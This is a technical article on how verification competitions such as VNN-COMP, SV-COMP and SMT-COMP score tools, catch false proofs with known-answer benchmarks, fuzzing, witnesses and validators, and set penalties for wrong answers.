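| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Wrong answers, zero tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
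|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |

The more generous rule produced more errors because each newly accepted counterexample refuted a tool's proof. Only NNV and nnenum changed places, swapping fifth and sixth. SobolBox, which infers proofs from samples, came seventh under both rules, with by far the most wrong answers. The official placings use zero tolerance.

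In the detailed results, all 19 of NNV's errors were on a set of image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. With zero tolerance, NNV won this set by claiming proofs for 190 of the 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 and found violations in 29. The set's proposers had deliberately included tasks with known counterexamples, which made up about 18% of the set, or roughly 36 tasks. If that share is right, at least 26 or so of NNV's proofs had to be false. The tolerant check caught 19 of them, and the zero-tolerance check caught none. NNV's developers describe a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

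The additional errors of NeuralSAT (12) and CORA (18) were all on SoundnessBench, a set of 50 tasks in which every property is false by design. With zero tolerance, α,β-CROWN earned points for finding violations in all 50 tasks, but NeuralSAT and CORA also earned points for their 30 false proofs, even though the organisers could have looked up the answers. Kaulen and colleagues write that they will explore using known answers as the standard in future.

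A tolerance can also lead to a correct tool being penalised. Suppose h₁ exceeds h₂ for every allowed input, but by only 0.0000005 at the closest one. The property holds, and a verifier may rightly prove it, but a rival could submit that closest input and have it accepted as a counterexample under a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. PyRAT's two errors, both on a set about small camera movements, may be cases of this kind, because its developers say it accounts for rounding. They may equally be real mistakes. The answer depends on whether the specification is about exact numbers or about the network as a particular machine runs it, a distinction that VNN-LIB now makes explicit with `real`.

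### Tasks built around a known answer

Checking counterexamples cannot expose false proofs in a set of tasks where no one can find a counterexample, so a program that answered "unsat" every time would get full marks on it. In VNN-COMP 2023, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of vision transformer tasks in which no entrant found a violation. Marabou, another verifier, reported all of them as proved. The organisers later found that these proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

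The set had this weakness because its proposers discarded every picture for which an attack (a heuristic search for inputs that change a network's answer) found a counterexample, which also removed the tasks that would expose a false proof. They now warn in their description that the set may not reveal unsoundness. In 2025 the entrants again found no violations in it. The same team's CIFAR-100 set is better designed in this respect, because NNV was caught on the violated tasks they left in.

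Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to contain counterexamples that attacks miss. They started from random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, gave each input one of two labels at random, and allowed every number to change by up to ε. For half of the inputs, they picked a secret point near a corner of the allowed region, where every number has changed by at least 98% of ε. They trained the network to give the wrong label at that point and the right label everywhere else in the region.

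These two demands pull against each other, and ordinary training did not satisfy both. The researchers needed two adjustments:

- They trained the network to prefer the wrong label at the secret point by only a small margin. A large margin makes the surrounding area look suspicious, and attacks then find the point.
- They attacked the network throughout training and taught it to resist the 300 most recent attacks on each input, not just the latest. Resisting only the latest one tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones.

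Tests without the second adjustment produced no hidden counterexamples. After training, the researchers attacked every network again with much stronger methods and kept only the counterexamples that remained hidden, which left 206 in 26 networks. In two networks examined more closely, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs with the correct label, which helps to explain why attacks miss them. The researchers also included 260 ordinary tasks without planted counterexamples, so that a developer could not assume that every property was false.

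Three well-known verifiers reported proofs that had to be wrong. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each gave ten false proofs when set to split cases by neuron on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of numbers with its mean. Both tools use a software library, auto_LiRPA, which treated the step from one window to the next as always equal to the window's width and gave wrong bounds without warning when it wasn't. The library's developers have since fixed the fault. Keyi Shen and Huan Zhang, two of the researchers who exposed the error, also work on α,β-CROWN.

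The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on a network with a different activation function and on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the errors come from how it works with the optimisation program Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

Tools that share code can agree on a wrong answer. The two tools that later came first and second in 2025 both gave wrong answers because of a bug in a library they shared. If a contest had set its expected answers by majority vote, it would have counted these as independent confirmation.

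Zhou and colleagues also measured how large an error has to be before their tasks reveal it, by deliberately breaking α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and running them on four of the networks. In one test they narrowed the ranges that the tools compute, and the first false proof appeared only after they had narrowed them by 26% to 50%. In another they made the tools randomly skip some of the new cases at each step, and the first false proof appeared only when the tools skipped 38% to 45% of them. A verifier with a subtler bug would pass, so the method is much weaker at finding small errors in the core calculation, though it is good at finding gross errors in rarely used features, such as the pooling fault.

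The contest version of SoundnessBench is also limited because its public description states that every task has a counterexample, so a developer who reads it knows that "unsat" is always wrong. The original collection included ordinary tasks meant to prevent this.

SAT ReLU, a set by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, has known answers of both kinds. Manino generated 100 random formulas over true/false variables, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, and translated each into a small network. Each formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", that must all be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can detect a broken clause:

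> u = max(0, c − a − b)

This is 1 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 otherwise. The first output can then be y₁ = 1 − (the sum of all the u's), which reaches 1 only if every clause is true. But a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network also has to rule out the values in between. Two ReLUs per variable are enough:

> t(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

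This quantity is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, with a peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5. If the second output y₂ sums this quantity over all the variables, the condition y₂ ≤ 0 allows only true/false values. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the original formula is satisfiable. Manino's networks have this size, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable.

α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 of these tasks in 2025. In the same contest NeuralSAT and CORA gave 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench. Manino's networks have a single hidden layer and mainly test whether a verifier covers all its cases, so a perfect result there is no protection against errors in other kinds of network.

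### How much a clean record is worth

SMT-COMP 2025 recorded no errors among the 5,168 answers that cvc5 gave in the division for equality and machine arithmetic. If errors were independent and random, we could be 95% confident that cvc5's error rate was below about 3 ÷ 5,168, or one in 1,700. That would be a strong guarantee, but some answers may count as correct only because nothing contradicted them, and errors tend to cluster in particular features. For example, the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN made no false claims on 24 of the 26 networks that Zhou and colleagues built, but on the other two it was wrong on most or all of the hidden counterexamples.

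One way to look for such clusters is fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Dominik Winterer, who chaired SMT-COMP in 2026, has done much of this work on SMT solvers, and the contest's rules disclose it alongside the solvers that the other organisers develop. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, combined two formulas of known status into a new one whose status follows from theirs. Take two satisfiable formulas:

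> x > 0
> y < 0

Introduce a new variable z that stands for x + y. Then x equals z − y, and y equals z − x, so one can rewrite the pair as:

> z − y > 0
> z − x < 0

Any solution of the old formulas gives a solution of the new ones. For example, x = 1 and y = −1 give z = 0, and both lines hold. A solver that answers unsat is therefore wrong, whatever other solvers answer. A similar construction works for two unsatisfiable formulas. In four months the researchers found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of them soundness bugs, in Z3 and CVC4, two of the leading solvers.

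The same three researchers then tried a simpler method in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020). They swapped operators in existing formulas, for instance < for ≤, and compared the solvers' answers. A swap can change whether a formula is satisfiable, so the right answer is no longer known and the method can't reveal a mistake that both solvers share. It still led to 819 confirmed bugs in the same two solvers in a year, including 184 soundness bugs.

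These numbers don't mean that solvers are usually wrong. The generated formulas are strange ones that users might never write, and the developers fixed most of the bugs. *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration* (Winterer and Su, 2024) tested 61 releases of Z3, CVC4 and its successor cvc5 from six years, and its results suggest that recent versions are more correct than older ones. It still found 102 bugs, and the developers confirmed 76 of them. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used a language model to write programs that generate test formulas, and reported another 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5.

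Fuzzing and contests probably give such different results because they use different inputs. Developers can repeatedly test their solvers on the public SMT-LIB formulas and fix any errors they find. A fuzzer generates formulas that no developer has seen, many of which combine features in unusual ways. A clean contest record is therefore good evidence that a solver is correct on formulas like those in the library, but weaker evidence that it is correct on others.

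Rounding adds a weakness for neural networks that more test tasks can't remove, because a proof may be correct in exact arithmetic but false for the machine that runs the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard took existing networks trained in the ordinary way and found inputs that violate properties already proved by a verifier that was complete in theory.

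In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks that combine very large and very small numbers, as in the sum with 100,000,000 above, so that rounding in the verifier hides something the network does when it runs. They could add such a component to any network as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and the verifier missed it. Tiny random changes to the network's parameters defeated this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible.

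Some verifiers keep track of their own rounding errors, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this is not enough. These verifiers correctly bound what the network would compute with exact numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculation and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

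Their networks are deliberately malicious, and an engineer who trains a network in good faith is unlikely to produce one by accident. The engineer can also require h₁ to exceed h₂ by at least 0.001, which leaves room for any rounding error smaller than that. The margin gives no protection if someone has designed the network to magnify its rounding errors. The verifier would then have to model the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network, which takes far more computation.

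## How wrong answers are penalised

Organisers have to decide how heavily to penalise a wrong answer. If the penalty is too light, a tool can gain points by guessing. Too heavy a penalty may lead developers to switch off techniques that are nearly always right, or to stay away from the contest.

### Points and the break-even error rate

SV-COMP awards 2 points for a correct "true" and 1 point for a correct "false", usually only if another tool confirms the witness. It deducts 32 points for a wrong "true" and 16 for a wrong "false". VNN-COMP awards 10 points for any correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The first SMT-COMP, in 2005, awarded 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 8 for a wrong "unsat" and 4 for a wrong "sat".

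Suppose that a correct answer gains g points, a wrong one loses l points, and the answer has a chance p of being wrong. An "unknown" earns nothing, so the expected gain from answering is

> (1 − p) × g − p × l

The expected score for an answer is positive when its probability of being wrong, p, is below the break-even error rate g/(g + l), where g is the number of points gained for a correct answer and l the number lost for a wrong one. For a "true" answer in SV-COMP, the break-even rate is 2/(2 + 32), or 1/17.

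Penalties can also be much milder. SL-COMP is a contest for solvers of separation logic, which is used to reason about computer memory. According to its scoring page at IRIF, a computer science institute in Paris, a solver earns 10 points for a solved task, loses 10 for a wrong "unsat" and loses 1 for a wrong "sat". The organisers penalise a wrong "sat" less because it is imprecise but still sound for program verification, as it leads to a false alarm, not a false proof. A solver with a negative total gets no stars, but it may receive a coffee cup if it solved a good number of problems.

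| Contest | Answer | If right | If wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP since 2021 | "true" | +2 | −32 | 1/17 (5.9%) |
| SV-COMP since 2021 | "false" | +1 | −16 | 1/17 (5.9%) |
| VNN-COMP 2024 and 2025 | either | +10 | −150 | 1/16 (6.3%) |
| SMT-COMP 2005 | "unsat" | +1 | −8 | 1/9 (11%) |
| SMT-COMP 2005 | "sat" | +1 | −4 | 1/5 (20%) |
| SL-COMP | "unsat" | +10 | −10 | 1/2 (50%) |
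| SL-COMP | "sat" | +10 | −1 | 10/11 (91%) |

In SV-COMP, "true" carries twice the reward and twice the penalty that "false" does, so both answers require the same confidence. Answering "true" raises the expected score if the chance that the property holds is above 16/17 (about 94%), and answering "false" raises it if that chance is below 1/17. In between, "unknown" is the best answer.

Blind guessing loses points in SV-COMP. In the 2026 results, the largest category, C.ReachSafety, has 11,308 programs that meet their specification and 3,067 that do not. Even if witnesses were not required, a verifier that always answered "true" would earn 22,616 points and lose 98,144.

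The break-even rate matters more when a developer decides whether to enable a new technique. Suppose the technique proves 300 more properties correctly and 10 wrongly, an error rate of 3.2%. Before any normalisation, it would add 280 points in SV-COMP (600 − 320) and 1,500 in VNN-COMP (3,000 − 1,500), so a developer who cared only about the score would enable it.

Most leading tools make far fewer errors than that. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C programs in SV-COMP 2026, gave 10 wrong answers among about 17,300 definite ones, or about 0.06%. But Beyer and Strejček also list iekke, a new verifier that came third in the concurrency category with 44 false alarms and 22 wrong proofs. Those 66 errors made up about 2.4% of its definite answers, less than half the break-even rate.

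### Fewer errors first

SMT-COMP no longer ranks solvers by points within a division. Winterer and colleagues compare the number of errors first, then the number of correct answers, and then the time taken. In one 2025 division, cvc5 gave 5,168 correct answers and made no errors. A solver with 8,930 correct answers and one error would have ranked below cvc5, and also below a solver that answered "unknown" 8,931 times.

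In SMT-COMP, an answer counts even if the solver then crashes, and Winterer and colleagues warn developers not to print "sat" or "unsat" by mistake. In the track where solvers answer a series of queries, one wrong answer cancels all the correct ones in that series.

Ranking by errors first can reverse the order of the winners. These are the three medallists for Java programs in SV-COMP 2026:

| Verifier | Tasks solved | Wrong answers | SV-COMP score | Place by score | Place if errors came first |
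|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBMC | 1,033 | 14 | 1,561 | 1 | 3 |
| GDart | 920 | 2 | 1,470 | 2 | 2 |
| JLiSA | 617 | 0 | 1,311 | 3 | 1 |

All but one of JBMC's wrong answers were false proofs. An engineer trying to find as many bugs as possible might still choose JBMC, but someone who planned to rely on its proofs unchecked should hesitate.

SMT-COMP also has a "best overall" ranking across divisions, with a milder penalty. If a solver answers n of a division's N tasks correctly, its score for the division is

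> (n/N)² × log₁₀ N, if it made no errors
> −2 × log₁₀ N, if it made at least one

The organisers add up these scores across all the competitive divisions the solver entered. Squaring n/N favours solvers that solve nearly all of a division, and the logarithm stops the largest divisions from dominating the total. Winterer and colleagues say the −2 balances the community's interest in reliable solvers against the risk of stifling innovation. They calculate that a solver able to solve every task in a division gains by entering if its chance of a soundness bug there is below 1/(1 + 2), about 33%.

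That figure applies only to a solver that can answer every task. If a solver can answer a fraction f of the tasks, its gain is f² and the break-even chance is f²/(f² + 2), which is 11% for half of the tasks and 2% for a fifth. Developers of a new solver that covers little of a division therefore need to be more certain that it is sound than developers of an established one, which works against the organisers' wish to protect innovation.

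The 33% is also the chance of at least one error in a whole division, not in a single answer. With cvc5's share of 58%, the break-even chance is 14%. If errors were independent, a solver giving 5,168 answers would have to be wrong less than once in about 33,000 answers to stay below that. The −2 penalty is therefore much heavier than it looks beside SV-COMP's −32, although errors after the first in the same division add no penalty in this ranking.

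### Normalisation changes the price of an error

SV-COMP combines its categories so that a large one does not drown out the others. If k categories have scores s₁ to sₖ and task counts n₁ to nₖ, the combined score is

> (s₁/n₁ + … + sₖ/nₖ) × (n₁ + … + nₖ)/k

If two categories have 1,000 and 100 tasks, their average size is 550. Giving a wrong proof instead of a right one loses the verifier 34 points: the 32-point penalty plus the 2 points it would have earned. This lowers the combined score by 34/1,000 × 550 = 18.7 points in the large category and 34/100 × 550 = 187 points in the small one. A correct proof is also worth ten times as much in the small category (11 points against 1.1), so the break-even error rate is 1/17 in both. But a developer with limited time gains ten times as much by fixing a wrong answer in the small category.

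Score normalisation decided first place at SV-COMP 2026. CPAchecker solved 21,632 C tasks with 4 errors, while UAutomizer solved 16,550 with 10 errors. If Beyer and Strejček had simply added up the scores of the six main categories, CPAchecker would have won by 30,780 to 29,363. With normalisation, UAutomizer won by 31,472 to 27,979, largely because it did better in the termination category, which has only 2,146 tasks. CPAchecker's biggest lead was in C.ReachSafety, which has 14,375 tasks.

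VNN-COMP normalises scores differently, giving the best tool in each task set 100 points and the others a share of 100 in proportion to their raw points. Under the official rule in 2025, CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, made one error in each of two sets. In safeNLP, which has 1,080 tasks, the error lowered its score by 1.4 points. In cersyve, a set of 12 tasks about safety certificates for controllers, CORA solved the other 11. Its raw total was 110 − 150 = −40, so it received 0 for the set instead of the 91.7 it would have had if it had answered "unknown" on the task it got wrong.

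Because scores are divided by the best tool's points, an undetected false proof can also lower every other tool's score. NNV claimed 190 proofs on the CIFAR-100 images and earned 1,900 raw points, the most for that set, so α,β-CROWN's 1,290 points became a score of 67.9. Under the tolerant rule, which exposed 19 of NNV's proofs as false, α,β-CROWN scored 100 for the same answers.

### SobolBox: 55 wrong answers and 593 points

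SobolBox is a test case for how well VNN-COMP's penalties work against a tool that does not prove anything. It spreads sample inputs evenly over the allowed region and uses an optimiser to push the outputs to their extremes. If the resulting range of outputs does not violate the specification, the tool answers "unsat". In the 2025 regular track, it gave 55 wrong answers and still scored 593.3 points. Under the tolerant rule, it had 437 wrong answers and scored 529.0 points.

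Kaulen and colleagues count 55 "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. Some of these may be claims of a violation without a valid counterexample rather than false proofs. Of the total, 33 came from SAT ReLU, the set built from true/false formulas, 21 from safeNLP and one from ACAS Xu.

The penalties for its errors lowered SobolBox's score by only about 47 points. Without them it would have scored about 640 and still finished last of seven, 100 points behind nnenum.

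In VNN-COMP's detailed results, a negative total for a task set becomes 0, though the published scoring rules do not mention this floor. SobolBox had 10 correct answers and 33 wrong ones on SAT ReLU, for a raw total of −4,850. Its first error cancelled the 100 points it had earned there, and the other 32 did not lower its score further. If the organisers had kept the negative total, SobolBox would have had about 108 points overall.

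The other reason is that the organisers' official check missed most of SobolBox's false proofs on safeNLP. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks in that set, with 433 proofs and 647 violations, and received points for all of them. SobolBox received points for 795 proofs, so at least 362 of these contradicted violations that the organisers had also accepted. Under the tolerant rule, 382 of the 795 proofs became errors. With zero tolerance, those 382 answers had earned SobolBox 3,820 points, while the 21 errors that the organisers did catch lost it 3,150, so its wrong answers gave it a net gain of 670 raw points.

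The break-even formula needs a correction for such cases. If organisers detect only a share d of the wrong answers and pay for the rest as if they were correct, the break-even error rate rises to

> g/(d × (g + l))

Under VNN-COMP's scoring, if the organisers catch every error, answering gives a tool a higher expected score than abstaining when its chance of being wrong is below 1/16. If they catch half the errors, the threshold rises to 1/8. If they catch one in sixteen or fewer, answering raises the expected score however likely the answer is to be wrong. On the safeNLP benchmark, they caught 21 of 403 errors, or about one in nineteen.

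The floor matters even when the check catches more errors. Under the tolerant rule, these would have been the totals with and without it:

| Tool | Published score | Score if negative totals counted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1600.0 | 1600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1360.1 | 1060.1 |
| PyRAT | 1218.5 | 1218.5 |
| CORA | 954.6 | 381.3 |
| nnenum | 740.8 | 740.8 |
| NNV | 697.3 | 608.9 |
| SobolBox | 529.0 | −457.6 |

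NeuralSAT would have fallen from second to third and CORA from fourth to sixth, mainly because of their false proofs on SoundnessBench. The official zero-tolerance ranking would have stayed the same.

Without a floor, a single mistake in a tiny set could decide the whole contest. In a set of 12 tasks, one error subtracts 125 points after normalisation, more than a tool can earn in any set. However, with a floor at zero, a tool with no points in a set risks nothing by guessing there. SMT-COMP's flat −2 also limits the damage, but a solver with an error still ends up worse off than one that never entered the division.

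SV-COMP sets no lower limit on scores. Infer, a bug finder from Meta that the organisers ran without active support from its developers, scored −131,447 in one category. The largest category, C.ReachSafety, offers at most 23,331 points. Infer's score did not affect the medals, because the organisers leave such tools out of the rankings and give medals only for positive scores.

### How the penalties have changed

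SMT-COMP's first rules penalised a wrong "unsat" twice as heavily as a wrong "sat". The organisers were more lenient on a wrong "sat" because they treated it as a failure of completeness, in which the solver misses a contradiction, and they considered completeness harder to achieve than soundness. Today's rules count both mistakes equally as errors, and no number of correct answers can make up for either one.

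From 2014 to 2018 SMT-COMP ranked solvers across divisions by adding up their scores in every division they entered. The organisers dropped this ranking in 2019 because it favoured solvers that entered many divisions, and replaced it with two awards, one for the biggest lead over the runner-up in a division and one for the largest unique contribution. The second award excludes any solver with an error in the division concerned. In 2025 the organisers brought back a "best overall" ranking alongside the two awards.

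VNN-COMP has raised its penalty for wrong answers. The penalty was 100 points in the *VNN-COMP 2021 Report* (2021). A proof or a hard-to-find violation earned 10 points, and a violation that random tests or a simple attack could find earned 1. The break-even error rate was therefore 1/11 for most answers and 1/101 for easy violations. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) give the penalty as 150 points and note that it was higher than in 2022, without saying why. By then the organisers had also dropped the lower reward for easy violations and the bonus for fast answers. Removing the speed bonus also discouraged risky answers slightly, because a bonus makes a correct answer worth more and so raises the break-even rate.

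SV-COMP has kept essentially the same points since 2021 but has changed how it adds them up. Until 2024 the normalisation formula counted void tasks, on which nobody could score, but it has excluded them since 2025. In 2026 Beyer and Strejček added C.TrueOverall, a ranking that counts only "true" answers, to complement the existing one for "false" answers. The separate rankings help users see which kind of error a tool makes. For example, Theta scored 11,885 for its "true" answers and −329 for its "false" ones, so it lost more points on false alarms than it gained from correctly reported violations.

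### Do harsh penalties keep new tools out?

Trust is the main argument for harsh penalties, and it is strongest for SMT solvers because other tools depend on them. A software verifier may need thousands of solver answers for one program. If a solver gave one wrong answer in a thousand, and the errors were independent, a proof that used a thousand answers would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Not every error would make the final result wrong, but the verifier's users could not easily tell which ones did. Winterer and colleagues consider a solver untrustworthy for the whole division if it makes any error.

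Critics of harsh penalties can reply that a new tool usually has bugs its developers could fix in a day, and that the ranking penalises it as though its method were unsound. Luck also affects the ranking when one error outweighs everything else. Suppose a bug affects one formula in 10,000. A solver that answers 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has about a 10% chance of hitting the bug, and one that answers 5,000 has about a 39% chance, so the stronger solver is more likely to lose its place because of the same bug.

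SV-COMP 2026 gives little sign that penalties of 16 and 32 points deter newcomers. Twelve new verifiers took part, and three won medals. UParalizer won the overflow category with no wrong answers, although it belongs to the same family of tools as UAutomizer and so was not built from scratch. JLiSA won a Java medal with no wrong answers, and iekke won a medal despite 66 wrong answers. SMT-COMP ranks entrants by errors first, which would have moved JLiSA up and iekke down, so stricter rules can help some newcomers and hurt others. SobolBox entered VNN-COMP even though its developer openly described its proofs as unsound.

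These examples can't settle the question, because lists of entrants omit the teams that stayed away. They also do not show how many developers entered a cautious version of their tool and left out the most interesting part.

Organisers can reduce the risk for newcomers without weakening the penalties for errors in the final ranking. SV-COMP does this with its training phase. SMT-COMP allows two weeks between a solver's first and final versions, mainly for fixing bugs. It also lets a team enter a second, experimental solver, whose errors do not count against the first, and gives a commendation to new entrants that beat an existing solver in some division. These arrangements address most of the objection about quick fixes.

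The safeNLP results suggest that VNN-COMP needs to catch more wrong answers more urgently than it needs a larger penalty. Doubling the penalty to 300 would have turned SobolBox's net gain from wrong answers into a net loss, but it would also have doubled the points a careful tool loses for a single rounding error. If the organisers had caught even a tenth of the 403 wrong answers, the existing penalty of 150 would have been enough to produce a net loss.

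## Witnesses, models and proofs that others can check

Organisers can catch more wrong answers if every tool must justify its answers in a form that another program can check. This is usually easy for a violation, because anyone can run the counterexample. VNN-COMP runs counterexamples on the neural networks, although rounding complicates the check.

The claim that no violation exists covers every input, so a single run cannot prove it. A computer could try all 2³² inputs of `magnitude` in seconds, but a function with two such inputs has 2⁶⁴ combinations, and trying a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. A proof replaces these trials with an argument, which someone then has to check.

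### One SV-COMP task from verdict to points

Here is a small program whose loop can run any number of times. In SV-COMP programs, the function in the loop condition can return any value.

```c
int main(void) {
    unsigned int x = 0;
    while (__VERIFIER_nondet_int()) {
        x = x + 2;
    }
    assert(x != 7);
}
```

The assertion always holds, but a verifier can't prove it by checking that each round of the loop preserves it. If all we know is that x is not 7, then x could be 5, and the next round would make it 7. The proof needs a stronger statement, which is that x is always even. This is a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time the program reaches the start of the loop. Checking it takes three steps:

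1. The invariant holds at the start, because 0 is even.
2. Each round preserves it, because x + 2 is even if x is. This remains true when the number wraps round, since 2³² is even.
3. It implies the assertion, because 7 is odd.

An SMT solver can check each step immediately. For the second step, it searches for an even x such that x + 2 is odd, and returns unsat because none exists.

When a verifier in SV-COMP answers "true" on such a task, it also writes a correctness witness, a file with the invariants it used. Leaving out the lines that identify the tool and the task, the witness for this program would look roughly like this:

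```yaml
- entry_type: invariant_set
  content:
  - invariant:
      type: loop_invariant
      location:
        file_name: even.c
        line: 3
        function: main
      value: x % 2 == 0
      format: c_expression
```

According to Beyer and Strejček, a script first checks that the witness is in a supported format, that its type matches the verdict, and that its syntax is valid. If any of these checks fails, the task counts as unsolved. Otherwise, the organisers run the suitable validators, which are tools that check witnesses. Each validator can confirm the witness, refute it or give up. A verifier that answers "true" gets 2 points if that is the expected result and at least one validator confirms the witness. A correct answer that no validator confirms gets no points. If the expected result is "false", the verifier loses 32 points.

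Some verifiers lose many points because validators don't confirm their witnesses. In the C.ReachSafety category, ESBMC-kind gave no wrong answers and came second with 11,037 points, 1,829 behind CPAchecker. It also gave 2,456 correct answers that no validator confirmed, about a quarter of its correct answers. These would have been worth between 2,456 and 4,912 points before normalisation, so ESBMC-kind might have won the category with better witnesses. The validators may be partly at fault, because they can fail to confirm a valid witness.

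A validator can also confirm a witness that contains no useful information. Suppose the witness for the program above gave the invariant x >= 0, which is always true for an unsigned number and doesn't help the proof. A validator that found the even-number argument by itself could still confirm that the program was correct, but only by repeating the verifier's work. Until 2025 validators had 15 minutes of processor time for a correctness witness, as much as the verifiers had for the task. In 2026 the organisers cut this to 5 minutes, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the task is to solve. The limit for violation witnesses is 1.5 minutes.

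Violation witnesses are easier to check, but some need more than a single run. A witness may fix only some of the program's choices and leave the validator to find the rest. Non-termination is even harder to check, because a validator cannot run a program forever. If the loop condition above were `x != 7`, the loop would never end, and the evidence would be that x starts even, stays even, and so never reaches 7. Showing that a program violates the termination property therefore takes the same kind of argument as proving the original assertion. In 2026 the organisers added 17 handcrafted tasks to test whether validators handle such witnesses correctly.

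### Where a bare "true" still earns points

SV-COMP cannot require witnesses that nobody has a format for, or that too few validators can check. In 2026 the rules for C programs were:

| Property | Does a "true" answer need a confirmed witness? |
|---|---|
| Forbidden function never reached | Yes, except for programs with arrays, floating-point numbers, heap memory or concurrency |
| No signed overflow | Yes, except for concurrent programs |
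| Termination | No, validators checked the witnesses on trial only |
| Memory safety, memory cleanup, no data races | No, the contest supported no correctness witnesses |

SV-COMP was also trialing correctness witnesses for assertions in Java programs, and it supported none for runtime exceptions. Where the contest does not require a confirmed witness, a verifier gets its points whenever its answer of "true" matches the expected result.

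The SV-COMP medal tables offer weak evidence that correctness witnesses prevent wrong proofs. The medallists in the six main C categories and in Java gave 42 wrong proofs in those categories, all in memory safety (2), concurrency (26) and Java (14), where correctness witnesses did not count. The medallists in reachability, overflow, termination and software systems gave none. The evidence is weak because programs with threads and pointers are also harder to analyse correctly, and because the termination medallists gave no wrong proofs even though correctness witnesses did not count there either.

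The organisers are closing some of these gaps. Version 2.1 of the witness format covers concurrent programs and termination, and SV-COMP will require validation of these witnesses from 2027. The remaining gaps are harder to close because a witness has to describe memory. For a program that builds a linked list, an invariant might need to state that every pointer in a chain of unknown length leads to a valid block, which is much harder to write as a C expression than `x % 2 == 0`.

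### Who checks the validators

Validators are programs and have bugs too. A 2022 study found much room for improvement in them, and since 2023 SV-COMP has also run a contest for validators. In 2026 the validators processed 229,118 witnesses from the C verifiers and 135 handcrafted ones. This took 24 million runs and 8 years of processor time, compared with 9 years for one complete run of all the verifiers.

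Validators are scored with the same points as verifiers. Confirming a correctness witness counts like a "true" answer, and refuting one counts like a "false" answer. For violation witnesses the scoring is reversed, so a validator can gain or lose more points by refuting a witness than by confirming it. This is because a wrong refutation would suggest that a faulty program was correct.

Most witnesses come from correct answers, so a validator that confirmed everything could do well without checking anything. To prevent this, the organisers score good and bad witnesses separately and give both groups equal weight. In the trial category for concurrent programs, SV-COMP (2026) lists 4,749 correct witnesses and 123 wrong ones. Without the split, confirming all of them would earn 4,749 × 2 − 123 × 32 = 5,562 points. With it, the average is 2 points per good witness and −32 per bad one, and the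 formula gives

> (2 − 32) × (4,749 + 123)/2 = −73,080

The organisers know the right answer for the handcrafted witnesses, and they know that a witness for a wrong verdict should be refuted. The validators vote on all the others. If at least two validators reach a decision and at least 75% of them agree, the majority's answer becomes the expected result. Two or three voters must therefore be unanimous, but with four, three are enough. If the vote fails, the witness is void and affects nobody's score.

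Voting has several weaknesses. A validator that alone can handle a difficult witness gets no credit, because one vote is not enough. A correct validator is penalised when three others share a mistake. If its developers successfully contest the result, the organisers only remove the witness from the scoring. Beyer and Strejček themselves warn that the counts of wrong confirmations and refutations may not be completely objective.

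The votes may not be independent either. In the trial category for concurrent programs, UGemCutter received the maximum score of 7,308, UAutomizer received 7,291, Goblint received 764, and the other two participants scored 0. UGemCutter and UAutomizer both belong to the University of Freiburg's Ultimate family of tools, so most of the expected results must have come from two closely related programs agreeing with each other, and their high scores mostly measure that agreement.

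Many witnesses never get an expected result and are void. In the newer formats, 30,448 correctness witnesses were void and 105,754 counted. Among violation witnesses, 21,753 were void and 32,303 counted. Some validators also did badly on the witnesses that counted. LIV scored −65,595 points on correctness witnesses and Mopsa scored −15,899, although Mopsa won the software systems category as a verifier without giving a wrong answer.

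The rule for verifiers is more lenient than the vote, since one validator's confirmation is enough even if others refute the witness. This is reasonable because the verdict must also match the expected result. Without expected results, the same rule would accept a wrong verdict whenever one validator mistakenly confirmed its witness.

### Models and unsat cores in SMT-COMP

In its main track, SMT-COMP accepts "sat" and "unsat" without evidence, but two other tracks require it. In the Model-Validation Track, a solver has to give a model of each satisfiable formula, which is a set of values for all the variables that makes the formula true. For the constraints x < 0 and −x < 0 over 32-bit numbers, the model is x = −2,147,483,648. Winterer and colleagues check the models with a separate tool, Dolmen, which puts the values into the formula and evaluates it. A model that does not satisfy the formula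 counts as an error, just like a wrong "unsat", while an incomplete model scores zero.

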